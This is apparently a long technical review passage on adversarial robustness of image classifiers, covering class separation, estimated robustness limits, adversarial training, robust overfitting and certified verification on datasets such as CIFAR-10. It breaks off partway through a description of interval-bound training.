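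When the training data and architecture both change, the remainder should be large if robustness depends on the trained model, while the image effect should remain large if robustness belongs to the images. If the image effect shrinks only when the training data changes, that supports shared data as the explanation. If it shrinks only when the architecture changes, that supports similar designs. An effect that persists through both changes could still come from a shared learning method, so the comparison should also include classifiers that don't use gradient-based training, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

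No published study appears to have compared the radii of individual images across models with different architectures and separate training data. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines a related measure, the share of images that get different labels when the same training run is repeated. This measure detects when the decision boundary has moved past an image, but not when it has moved closer or farther away while staying on the same side of the image.

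Paiton and colleagues compared decision boundaries across network designs, datasets and random initializations, and found consistent overall patterns. But these patterns could stay the same even if the most robust images differed from one network to another. For example, if two images swap radii between networks, the average radius does not change.

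## Whether any test image is beyond protection

The four views differ on whether any classifier could protect an image on which every tested network fails under attack. If geometry or ambiguous labels set the limit, some test images will stay vulnerable however the network is trained. If the trained model determines the radius, a different decision boundary could protect any image. The feature-based view falls in between, because an image with few robust features may need a network that has learned quite different things about its class.

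In benchmarks, an image counts as protected when the classifier gives the image's assigned label to every point in the ball of allowed perturbations around it. Some classifier can always do this for a single image. One classifier can also do it for a whole set of images, unless two images with different labels have overlapping balls. Any classifier must then fail on at least one of those two.

### How far apart the classes are

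Under the maximum norm, two balls of size ε overlap when their centres are no more than 2ε apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked for such overlaps in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine classes). They call data r-separated if any two examples with different labels are at least 2r apart. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

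| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Between training images with different labels | From a test image to a training image with a different label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The distances between images with different labels are all greater than 2ε. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by 54 or more of the 255 steps in at least one colour value, while 2ε is only 16 steps at the usual budget of 8/255.

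The figures exclude a few images that are beyond protection. One SVHN picture appears twice in the training set, labelled "1" once and "5" once. Three Restricted ImageNet photographs also appear twice each, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. Because the labels conflict, any classifier gets at least one copy of each image wrong, even without an attack.

Separation under the maximum norm is also a weak requirement, because this norm measures only the largest of the 3,072 differences between two images. Two pictures identical except for one bright dot count as far apart. The distances reflect the classes to some extent, since Yang and colleagues found smaller distances when they assigned the labels at random.

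### A classifier for separated classes

Yang and colleagues proved that if a data distribution is r-separated, some classifier labels every input correctly, even under perturbations of size r. This classifier assigns each input to the class whose nearest member is closest to it.

Suppose the classes are at least 0.2 apart, so r = 0.1, and x is a cat whose nearest dog is 0.22 away. Its distance to the cats is zero. After a perturbation of 0.09, x is at most 0.09 from the cats and at least 0.13 from the dogs, so the nearest class is still "cat". In general, a perturbation smaller than r leaves an input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. Yang and colleagues divide the distances by r to get scores that change by at most 1/r per unit of distance. The resulting classifier is both smooth and accurate. They take this as evidence that accuracy and robustness don't inherently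 conflict.

The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every member of every class. To find out whether ordinary neural networks could represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained some with access to the test images and their labels. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 100% of the test images correctly without an attack and 99.99% under attack at a budget of 0.031. Robust accuracy was 99.90% on SVHN at the same budget and 99.98% on MNIST at a budget of 0.1.

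These figures come from attacks, so a better attack might find more failures. Still, they are strong evidence that a network of ordinary design can protect nearly all the given test images at once. These include ambiguous and mislabelled images, for which the network must have memorised labels that many people would reject. The limits from concentration don't rule out this result, because they apply only to classifiers with a minimum rate of ordinary error.

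### Images the classifier has not seen

The same design did far worse on the test images when it was trained without them. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it resisted attack on about 93% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images. A related method combined with dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave the best result. Dropout raised that method's robust accuracy on test images from 48.6% to 52.3% but lowered it on training images from about 91% to 79%.

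The nearest-class rule has the same weakness. A new photograph of a cat might be 0.4 from the nearest stored dog and 0.5 from the nearest stored cat. The rule would label the cat a dog, even though the classes are still well separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their distances come from samples, while their theorem concerns the whole distribution. Pictures from different classes might come much closer together, but so rarely that none appear in the test set.

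An artificial task devised by Tsipras and colleagues, and discussed by Yang and colleagues, suggests that distances between samples are of very little use for predicting what happens on new inputs. Each input has a label of +1 or −1. Its first value matches the label except in a small share of cases, and every other value comes from a normal distribution centred at r times the label. Suppose the first value matches the label for 95% of inputs, and there are 3,071 other values, with a standard deviation of 1 and an r of 0.05. The sum of those other values has the correct sign for 99.7% of inputs. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.1 can move their centre from 0.05 times the label to −0.05 times the label, and the sum then has the correct sign for only 0.3% of inputs. The sign of the first value alone is correct for 95% of inputs with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues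 proved that a classifier with an ordinary accuracy close to 100% on such a task must have low robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues reply that this theorem requires a budget of at least 2r, whereas typical budgets are much smaller than the separation of real images. But r in the theorem is the shift in the centre of each value, while r in their measurements is half the distance between two whole images. Among 60,000 inputs drawn from the artificial task, even the closest pair with different labels would differ by more than 3 in some value, which is over 30 times the budget. For CIFAR-10 the ratio is about 7. The artificial sample would easily pass the separation test, and a classifier that memorised it could protect every input in it, but no classifier could be both close to 100% accurate and highly robust on new inputs.

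A useful condition on the whole distribution has to allow for some overlap between classes. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) restates one from later work by Pal and colleagues. If each class has a region that holds all but a share δ of its inputs, and at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of another class's region, then there is a classifier that fails on at most a share δ + γ of inputs under attack.

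For example, suppose two classes of single numbers are normally distributed around 0 and 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 0.5. These classes are not separated, because either could produce any number. If each region extends 2 on either side of its centre, δ is 4.6% and γ is 0.1%, so some classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 95.3%. A classifier that switches from one class to the other at 3 reaches 99.4%.

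Emmanouilidis and colleagues point out that the condition gives no practical way to find the regions for real data. They derive explicit formulas for Gaussian classes, then apply them to the output of a pretrained network, where the classes may be roughly Gaussian. Until someone can verify such a condition for photographs, separation shows only that the given images can be protected, not that training on other images will protect them.

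### Published limits and achieved accuracy

Several researchers have estimated how much robustness is possible on CIFAR-10. The table compares these estimated limits with the best results at different dates. The last result is from *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024) by Chen, Dong and colleagues, who built a classifier from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

| Figure | Budget | Accuracy (%) | Basis | Source |
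|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit from concentration | 8/255 | About 90 | Estimate | Zhang and Evans |
| Limit from concentration and label uncertainty | 8/255 | About 82 | Estimate | Zhang and Evans |
| Limit of larger-scale adversarial training | 8/255 | About 90 | Extrapolation | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| Best model in 2021 | 8/255 | 66 | Attack | Zhang and Evans |
| Best model in July 2024 | 8/255 | 73.7 | Attack | Bartoldson and colleagues |
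| Limit from Bayes error | 2/255 | 67.49 | Estimate | Zhang and Sun |
| Best certified training in 2023 | 2/255 | 62.84 | Proof | Zhang and Sun |
| Diffusion classifier in 2024 | 0.5 (Euclidean) | 70.7 | Proof | Chen and colleagues |

The two results measured by attack follow the rules of RobustBench, which ranks more than 120 models. It tests each with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and accepts results from better attacks when researchers find them. Its robust accuracies can therefore fall after publication, and most have not been proven. The 73.7% model displaced one that had reached 71.1%.

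No model has reached any of the limits at 8/255. The first two apply only to classifiers with an ordinary error of at least 8%, so they don't cover the 2024 model, whose error is 6.3%. But such limits can only rise as the minimum error falls, and the better search by Prescott and colleagues put the concentration limit above 93.7% for an error of 5%. By these estimates, the 2024 model's robust accuracy was probably well below what geometry and label uncertainty allow.

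Bartoldson and colleagues derived the third limit by training networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images. They fitted the loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E is left. With generated images of perfect quality, E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with more than 10²¹ for their best model.

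That is an extrapolation across almost nine orders of magnitude, from one family of networks and one training method. It may be a good reason to look for better methods, but it can't be a limit on all classifiers, since Yang and colleagues' network used the test labels to reach a robust accuracy of 99.99% at nearly the same budget.

Zhang and Sun's limit of 67.49% is the only one that a published result appears to have exceeded. Their budget is 2/255 under the maximum norm, while Chen and colleagues' proofs use the Euclidean norm. The longest perturbation this budget allows changes all 3,072 values by 2/255, so its Euclidean length is (2/255) × √3072, or about 0.435. A proof at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 therefore covers every perturbation within Zhang and Sun's budget.

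Chen and colleagues certified 82.2% of images at a radius of 0.25 and 70.7% at 0.5. If the share falls steadily between those radii, it is about 74% at 0.435. They tested only 512 images, so the 70.7% has a standard error of about two percentage points and could be above 67.49% partly by chance. Each certificate also relies on sampling 10,000 noisy copies of the image, so it has a small chance of being wrong. But the estimate of 74% would be about three standard errors above the supposed limit. That gap, together with the flaws in the derivation of 67.49%, makes the figure hard to accept as a limit on every classifier.

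Zhang and Sun anticipate the objection that real datasets are well separated. They reply that taking or compressing a photograph loses information, so some uncertainty is unavoidable. Their example is a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. Such pictures exist, but they are too rare to make a third of the test set impossible to protect.

The 73.7% measured under attack is for a perturbation budget four times as large as the budget for the proved 70.7%, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A Euclidean proof would need a radius of 1.74 to cover the larger budget of 8/255. At a radius of 1.0, Chen and colleagues could certify only 38.2% of images.

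### When a perturbation changes what people see

An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or 8 brightness steps, can reverse any edge with a contrast of less than 16 steps, or draw a faint new edge across a plain area. For example, if a horse's leg has a brightness of 120 and the grass behind it 130, brightening the leg by 8 and darkening the grass by 8 changes the values to 128 and 122, which makes the leg lighter than the grass. In a blurred picture 32 pixels wide, a few low-contrast edges like this may be all that distinguishes a horse from a deer.

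In a small labelling test by Bartoldson and colleagues, three people were right about 64% of the time on average on the 2,629 perturbed images that had fooled the team's model. GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. The people's accuracy was about 25% lower than on the unperturbed versions, but even there it was no more than about 89%, so some of the images were hard to label before they were perturbed.

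If people would have labelled the other 7,371 perturbed images correctly, human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to their predicted limit of 90%, and suggest that both figures fall short of 100% because the attack changes what some images show. The match may be a coincidence, since the human figure depends on an untested assumption about those 7,371 images. The attack was also aimed at the network, and one aimed at people might lower their accuracy further.

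Earlier experiments cited by Bartoldson and colleagues also found that perturbations can mislead people, including on larger photographs. Perturbations made by attacking ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look. Those made by attacking robust networks fooled people more easily, and extra time did not always help. This fits the feature-based view, because if a robust network relies more on patterns that people also use, an attacker has to change those patterns to fool it. As networks become more robust, a growing share of the remaining "failures" may be images whose content has really changed.

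These results are compatible with the large distances between classes. The nearest CIFAR-10 training image from another class is at least 54 steps away, but a picture outside the dataset that people would put in another class can be within 8 steps. Bartoldson and colleagues' test produced about 280 such pictures, on which the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Adding one to the dataset with the label people gave it would reduce the smallest distance between classes to 8 steps or fewer, and the balls around the two pictures would overlap.

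When a perturbation makes a picture of a horse look like a deer, robustness as benchmarks define it is the wrong goal, because a classifier passes only if it still labels the picture "horse". Yang and colleagues' network kept the assigned label on almost every test image under attack, so it probably mislabels many pictures like this. About 440 other perturbed images in the labelling test showed no clear object, and a classifier could reasonably decline to label those.

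Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing from the benchmark any image that the attack can make invalid. This raises their model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated human average from 90.5% to 96.5%. The correction would differ for another model, because the attack would produce different perturbed pictures. On 1,902 of the remaining images, or 19% of the full test set, the attack fooled the model but the perturbed picture still fitted its label, so a better classifier could get them right.

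## Which images adversarial training protects

Adversarial training is the usual way to protect more images, and at common perturbation budgets it protects images that standard training does not. In Crawford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, it raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%, so it newly protected at least 60.9% of the test images.

It is less clear which images adversarial training protects. If it enlarges every image's radius (its distance from the decision boundary) in the same proportion, the only new images it protects are the previously unprotected ones that were furthest from the boundary. If it changes the order of the radii, it can also protect some images that were very close to the boundary.

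### The objective and one update

Adversarial training looks for the weights w that solve

minimise over w: the average over training images (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

where L is the network's loss. The inner maximum is an attack on each image, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the results. One update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with the weights held fixed, usually with seven or more steps of PGD.
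3. Compute the average loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

The next batch needs fresh attacks, because the network has changed.

A single adversarial training update can protect some images and make others vulnerable. For example, a linear classifier with weights (1, 1) is trained on three images from class A, each with two values. An attacker can change each value by up to 0.12, and the worst perturbation lowers both by that amount. With the loss log(1 + e^(−score)) and a learning rate of 1, one update on the perturbed images changes the weights to about (1.08, 0.91).

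| Image | Perturbed image | Radius before | Radius after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.3) | (0.38, −0.42) | 0.100 | 0.133 |
| (0.6, −0.4) | (0.48, −0.52) | 0.100 | 0.142 |
| (−0.3, 0.55) | (−0.42, 0.43) | 0.125 | 0.090 |

Robust accuracy rises from one image in three to two in three, but the classifier is no longer robust on the third image, the only one it had protected before. The first two images push the weights in the same direction, and their combined effect outweighs that of the third.

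Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, found the same conflict in real networks. They derived a formula for how fast the decision boundary moves away from an image during an update. The speed equals the rate at which the score gap grows at the nearest boundary point, divided by the slope of the gap there. They applied one adversarial update to each of two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one given standard training and the other adversarial training. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images with a radius below 8/255 on one network and 29.4% on the other, even though all these images were in the batch used to compute the update.

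These figures describe the direction of movement in one update on one batch of training images. Later updates may reverse that movement, so the figures don't show that a full training run leaves 29% of vulnerable images worse off.

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that over the course of standard training, the boundary moves closer to both training and test images, even late in training. Adversarial training kept the average distance relatively high. Under both methods, the boundary moved closer to misclassified images. The boundary must cross a misclassified image before the network can label it correctly, so this movement is not necessarily a failure.

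### Hard images and robust overfitting

Robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, while the network keeps improving on its training images. Researchers call this robust overfitting. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traced it to the hardest training images.

To measure difficulty, they attack every training image in each pass through the data and average its loss over all the passes. The difficulty of an image x is then

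d(x) = share of images with a lower average loss + ½ · share with the same average loss

If four images have average losses of 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 and 2.4, the third has a difficulty of 0.5 + ½ · 0.25 = 0.625, since the image itself counts among those with the same loss. Values near 1 mark the hardest images. Liu and colleagues report that network design and training length barely affect this ranking, which suggests that difficulty depends largely on the image and its label. The easiest pictures of planes look much alike, while the hardest are unusual, and some of those are ambiguous or mislabelled.

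They then trained networks on only 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, taking the easiest, the hardest or a random selection, with equal numbers from each class. With adversarial training at 8/255, robust overfitting occurred with the random images but not with the easiest ones. Networks trained this way on the hardest images failed almost completely on the test set, and neither longer training nor a different optimiser helped. Under standard training, networks still learned something useful from the hardest images, so the failure comes from combining hard images with adversarial training.

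One reason may be that a network's output has to change very sharply with its input to fit hard images under every allowed perturbation. Liu and colleagues estimated an upper limit on how fast each network's output can change with its input. The limit was 12 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest at a budget of 2/255, and 39 times as high at 8/255. Such limits are loose, so the ratios are only a rough guide. Liu and colleagues also proved that, for linear classifiers trained on Gaussian clusters with more dimensions than images, training on clusters closer together gives a higher robust error on new data, and that a larger budget widens the difference.

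When they trained on all 50,000 images, the network fitted the easy ones early. Robust test error rose late, just as the loss on the hard ones began to fall quickly. That timing doesn't prove that the hard images are responsible, but removing them is a more direct test. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without the extremes:

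| Training images | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Leaving the hardest images out of training makes the network robust on 156 more of the 10,000 test images but causes it to misclassify 249 more when there is no attack. Lee and colleagues suggest that the network memorises hard images using non-robust features, which would raise ordinary accuracy but lower robustness. They therefore keep the hard images but soften their labels, so the network need not be fully confident about them.

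Hard images can still improve robustness. When Liu and colleagues started with the easiest images and added progressively harder ones, the additions helped if training stopped early. The harm from hard images seems to come from fitting them too closely.

*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) explains robust overfitting differently. It compares training under weak attacks, which does not overfit, with training under strong attacks, which does. Weak attacks produced mainly images with a small loss, while strong attacks produced a more varied mixture. According to Lee and colleagues, the remedy Yu and colleagues proposed is meant to prevent overfitting to the small-loss images, which would mean that easy images cause at least part of the problem.

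*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) also rejects the idea that images fail under attack because the network has learned too little about them. By its measure of a model's "perception", adversarially trained networks had learned the failing images better than the ones that survived, while standard networks showed the reverse. The paper argues that the failing images can tolerate less change in perception before the network changes their label, and that training has fitted them too closely, which complicates the decision boundary. If so, training even harder on these images would be a mistake.

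### Protection for images that were never attacked

Adversarial training might have to protect each kind of image separately. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, tested this with Subset Adversarial Training. They divide the training images into a set A, which they attack, and a set B, which they leave unperturbed. The network trains on both, and its objective is the average of

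- w_A times the maximum loss in the ball, for images in A
- w_B times the ordinary loss, for images in B

The two weights are normally 1.

In one experiment, Losch and colleagues trained ten networks this way, each with a different CIFAR-10 class as set A. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at a Euclidean budget of 0.5. The "never attacked" column below averages a class's robust accuracy over the nine networks each trained with attacks on one of the other classes.

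| Class | Never attacked (%) | Only this class attacked (%) | All classes attacked (%) | Other nine classes when only this one is attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 55 | 94 | 85 | 17.1 |
| Truck | 48 | 92 | 81 | 21.9 |
| Horse | 41 | 89 | 79 | 27.3 |
| Plane | 33 | 89 | 77 | 25.7 |
| Ship | 33 | 92 | 81 | 24.5 |
| Frog | 21 | 93 | 77 | 28.4 |
| Dog | 18 | 61 | 53 | 34.9 |
| Bird | 18 | 80 | 53 | 34.3 |
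| Deer | 11 | 84 | 60 | 34.2 |
| Cat | 7 | 50 | 41 | 37.8 |

Without any adversarial training, robust accuracy was close to zero for every class. Training on attacks against one class therefore protects many images in other classes. At the level of classes, this protection goes mainly to images that were already easy to classify. More than half of the car images became robust when the network trained on attacks against a different class, but only 7% of the cat images did. Ordinary networks also make the fewest mistakes on cars and trucks and the most on cats and dogs.

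The easy classes are also the least useful to attack during training. Training on attacked cats gave the other nine classes 37.8% robust accuracy, more than twice as much as training on attacked cars. The benefit doesn't follow obvious similarities between classes, either. Training on attacked cats protected 53% of trucks, while training on attacked cars, which look much more like trucks, protected only 35%, possibly because the network learns to classify ambiguous vehicles as cars.

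The same tendency could explain why every class did better when it was the only one attacked. Robust accuracy on birds was 80% when only birds were attacked and 53% when all classes were. A network that labels doubtful pictures "bird" will get more birds right, but it will also mislabel more of the animals it confuses with birds. It can't favour every class in this way at once. Some of the images that adversarial training fails to protect may therefore be ones the network could have protected if only their class had been attacked.

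### Choosing which training images to attack

Losch and colleagues also chose individual images for set A. They ranked the training images by the entropy of a standard network's predictions, averaged over training, and counted images with uncertain predictions as hard. Attacking half the images brought robust accuracy close to that of full adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. Attacking the hardest images first worked much better than attacking the easiest first.

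That seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose networks failed when they trained on the hardest images, but the experiments differ in important ways. Losch and colleagues kept all the easy images in training, unperturbed, and stopped training at the best point. Their budget was also smaller, since a perturbation at 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. And entropy doesn't depend on the label, so a mislabelled picture of a dog gets a low score if the network is certain it shows a dog, while the measure that Liu and colleagues use gives it a high difficulty.

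Attacking a random half of the training images worked about as well as attacking the hardest half. Losch and colleagues conclude that closeness to the decision boundary matters less than they had expected, and that variety among the attacked images may matter more. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that test images far from the training data are easier to attack.

Training can attack even fewer images when the goal is to transfer robustness to a new task. Losch and colleagues trained a network on one dataset, froze all but its last layer, and fitted a small classifier on top for another dataset. Attacking 30% of the original images nearly matched full adversarial training on the new task, provided the attacked images had extra weight. When they attacked only ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8% with equal weights and 30% when attacked images had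 nine times the weight of the others.

Raina and Gales found more benefit in selecting images carefully. They further trained a Wide ResNet on adversarial examples made from part of the CIFAR-10 validation set, choosing the images at random, by the network's entropy, or with their detector of attackable images. They then attacked the trained network using PGD with a budget of 0.03. The detector's choices gave the most robust network at every fraction they tried, and making adversarial examples from about 40% of the images gave competitive robustness.

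However, Raina and Gales had trained the detector on the same validation images, so it was partly ranking images whose fragility it had already been trained on. The result still suggests that radii measured on some networks help to identify useful training images for another. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) measured fragility more directly, by running a simple attack on all the training images. Adversarial training on only the images most prone to the attack was 2 to 3.5 times faster, with comparable robustness.

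All these results concern which *training* images are worth attacking. A network may learn most from attacked cats and still protect mostly cars.

### A separate budget or weight for each image

Instead of choosing some images and ignoring the rest, a training method can treat every image differently. Several methods change the attack:

- Instance-adaptive adversarial training adjusts each image's budget during training.
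- MMA training, as Xu and colleagues describe it in their work on pedestrian detectors, estimates each image's radius from the shortest successful perturbation and sets the budget accordingly.
- Customized Adversarial Training also gives each image its own perturbation strength.
- Friendly Adversarial Training stops the attack once it has found a suitable misclassified example, so it doesn't always train on the worst one.

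Other methods change how much weight each image gets. GAIRAT gives more weight to images that PGD can break in fewer steps. MART, according to *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023), adds an objective term that emphasises misclassified images.

These designs have two opposite rationales. One is that a network has limited capacity and should use it on images whose outcome it can change. An image with a radius of 20/255 is already safe at 8/255, so enlarging its radius gains nothing, while an image with a radius of 6/255 needs only a small increase to become safe. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* follows this reasoning, and *Fairness is essential for robustness* augments hard examples to make robustness fairer.

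The other view is that some images cannot be protected, or only at the expense of others, and that training should stop trying to protect them. Liu and colleagues found that instance-adaptive training works this way in practice. Its perturbation budgets closely tracked their measure of difficulty, with a correlation of 0.884, and the hardest images got the smallest budgets. They also tested the idea directly by weighting images in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the true label under attack. For three images with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights are 0.57, 0.36 and 0.07. GAIRAT would tend to give the third image the most weight and the first the least.

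In a fast form of adversarial training, these weights raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. Softening the labels raised it to 51.17%. A softened label mixes the assigned label with a running average of the network's predictions under attack. If an image is labelled "cat" but the average is 60% cat and 40% dog, an equal mixture sets the target at 80% cat and 20% dog. The larger gain from softening suggests that changing the target for a hard image works better than ignoring the image.

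According to Liu and colleagues, Hitaj and others showed in 2021 that GAIRAT was vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. Xu, Sun and colleagues add that the number of steps an attack needs is an unreliable guide to an image's radius. GAIRAT may therefore have favoured the wrong images and been less robust than it appeared.

But the failure of one method doesn't refute the case for helping vulnerable images. Xu, Sun and colleagues built their own method, DyART, which optimises the radius R directly. It gives each image a loss of e^(−αR)/α, up to a cut-off radius beyond which the loss is zero. With α = 10, a small increase in a radius of 0.01 lowers the total loss about 2.5 times as much as the same increase in a radius of 0.1, so the boundary tends to move away from the most vulnerable images. They report better robustness than earlier defences at a range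 of perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

The two rationales may apply to different images. A clear picture of a cat can lie close to the boundary because the network has placed the boundary badly, and a larger weight could then help. A blurred picture that half of people call a dog may lie just as close, but no weight will make its label reliable. Neither the radius nor the loss distinguishes these cases. DyART defines the radius only for images that the network classifies correctly, which may exclude many of the mislabelled ones. A better test would collect about 50 human judgements for each training image, as CIFAR-10H does for the test images, and give extra weight only to vulnerable images with undisputed labels.

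### Counting the images gained and lost

Robust accuracy gives only the net change in the number of protected images, so finding out which images adversarial training protects requires comparing two models' results image by image. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) define a term for the images that lose protection. A robustness negative flip is a test image on which an attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one, with the attack run separately on each. They found such flips when they replaced robust image classifiers with more robust ones, so a model that is more robust overall can still be vulnerable on images that the old model protected. To reduce the number of flips, they add a penalty that keeps the new model's scores close to the old model's on images where the old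 one resisted attack.

They compare robust models with each other. When comparing standard with adversarial training, overall accuracies at least limit how many images could have gained or lost robustness. If a share a of images is robust under standard training and a share b under adversarial training, the share lost is at most the smaller of a and 1 − b, and the share gained is b − a plus the share lost. The table applies this to the CIFAR-10 networks of Crawford and colleagues. At 1/255, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy must lie between its 83.2% at 3/255 and its ordinary accuracy of 87.8%.

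| Budget | Robust after standard training (%) | Robust after adversarial training (%) | Gained (%) | Lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 83.2 to 87.8 | 16.7 to 33.5 | 0 to 16.8 |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 83.2 | 79.5 to 83.2 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 61.6 | 60.9 to 61.6 | 0 to 0.7 |

All these robust accuracies may be too high, because the attack was targeted. At the larger budgets, standard training leaves almost no images robust, so nearly every image that adversarial training protects is a gain. At 1/255, adversarial training could have made anywhere from none to one in six of the test images newly vulnerable. At very small budgets, verifiers can no longer prove some images robust after adversarial training. Banerjee and colleagues proved 20 fewer CIFAR-10 images robust at 0.2/255 on their adversarially trained network than on their standard one, so at least 20 images were proved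 robust only on the standard network.

Testing whether adversarial training mainly protects the images that were already furthest from the boundary requires more than counts of protected images. It requires each image's radius on both the standard and the adversarially trained network, measured with the same strong attack. Adversarial training protects 61.6% of test images at 8/255. If it preserves the order of the radii exactly, those will be the 61.6% with the largest radii on the standard network. If the old radii are irrelevant, it will protect only about 61.6% of that large-radius group, the same share as in the whole test set. Repeating both kinds of training from several random starts would separate the effect of adversarial training from chance.

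## Extending proofs of robustness to more of the test set

Adversarial training makes many images resist attack, but verifiers can prove few of them robust. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) adversarially trained a small convolutional network that still labelled 72.41% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack at 2/255. Given 1,000 seconds per image, their verifier proved none of the first ten robust, and they record the certified accuracy as about zero. Ten images are too few to establish that figure, since all ten would fail about 6% of the time even if a quarter of the images were provable, but the true certified accuracy is clearly far below 72%.

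We can prove more images robust either by using a tighter verifier on the same network or by training a network that is easier to verify. Training a different network may also change which images are robust.

### Tighter verifiers

Maleki and colleagues use the term "false negative" for a robust image that a verifier fails to certify. This happens when an incomplete verifier's bound is too loose, as in the earlier interval example, or when a complete verifier runs out of time.

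Maleki and colleagues compare three methods. The simplest uses straight-line bounds, their own adds conditions on selected pairs of units, and semidefinite programming adds a condition on the products of all the units together. Each extra condition rules out some impossible combinations of values, so the bound cannot get worse if all three methods start from the same limits on each unit. In that case, the tighter methods prove robustness for every image that the simplest one does, and sometimes for more.

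Tighter methods also take longer, so it helps to use them only where necessary. With ten classes, a proof has to rule out nine wrong labels. Maleki and colleagues try a fast verifier on each wrong label first and move to a slower one only if the first fails. On a small MNIST network, this cut average verification time by up to 86.30% while certifying as many images as semidefinite programming did alone.

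### Training for stable hidden units

A hidden unit is stable for an image if its incoming sum s keeps the same sign throughout the ball. Only unstable units add to the cases a complete verifier may have to consider. Xiao and colleagues therefore expect a network with 1,000 units, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 units, all unstable.

They encourage stability during training with an extra loss for each unit. If l and u are the lowest and highest values that interval arithmetic allows for s, the loss is

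−tanh(1 + l·u)

A unit with l = −2 and u = 3 has a loss of about 1. If training raises l to −0.1, the loss falls to −0.60, and if l reaches 1, the loss falls to about −1.

On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, a fairly strong version of this loss cut the number of unstable units by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, while ordinary accuracy fell by one percentage point. Weaker versions lowered accuracy by less than half a point and made verification 4 to 13 times faster. On CIFAR-10, verification became 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies (%), with a limit of two minutes per image.

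| Budget | Stability loss | No attack | Under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | No | 64.64 | 51.58 | 45.53 |
| 2/255 | Yes | 61.12 | 49.92 | 45.93 |
| 8/255 | No | 50.69 | 31.28 | 7.09 |
| 8/255 | Yes | 40.45 | 26.78 | 20.27 |

At 8/255, training with the stability loss nearly tripled the share of test images proved robust, from 7.09% to 20.27%, although the share that resisted attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain in proofs mainly to faster verification, which let the verifier finish more of them in time. Each network's true robust accuracy lies somewhere between its two figures, so the network trained without the loss may well have been robust on more images.

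These results date from 2018, when complete verification required very small networks. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, a larger MNIST network was slightly more accurate under attack than the smaller one (93.25% versus 92.05%), but the verifier proved robustness for only 59.60% of the images it tried, compared with 80.68% for the smaller network.

### Training on interval bounds

Most certified training now uses interval bounds in the loss itself. One update has five steps:

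1. Draw a batch of training images and set the current budget ε.
2. Surround each image with a box that extends ε above and below every pixel value.
3. Carry the box through the network. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns a box with centre c and half-width r into one with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute weights. A relu unit is applied to both ends of its range.
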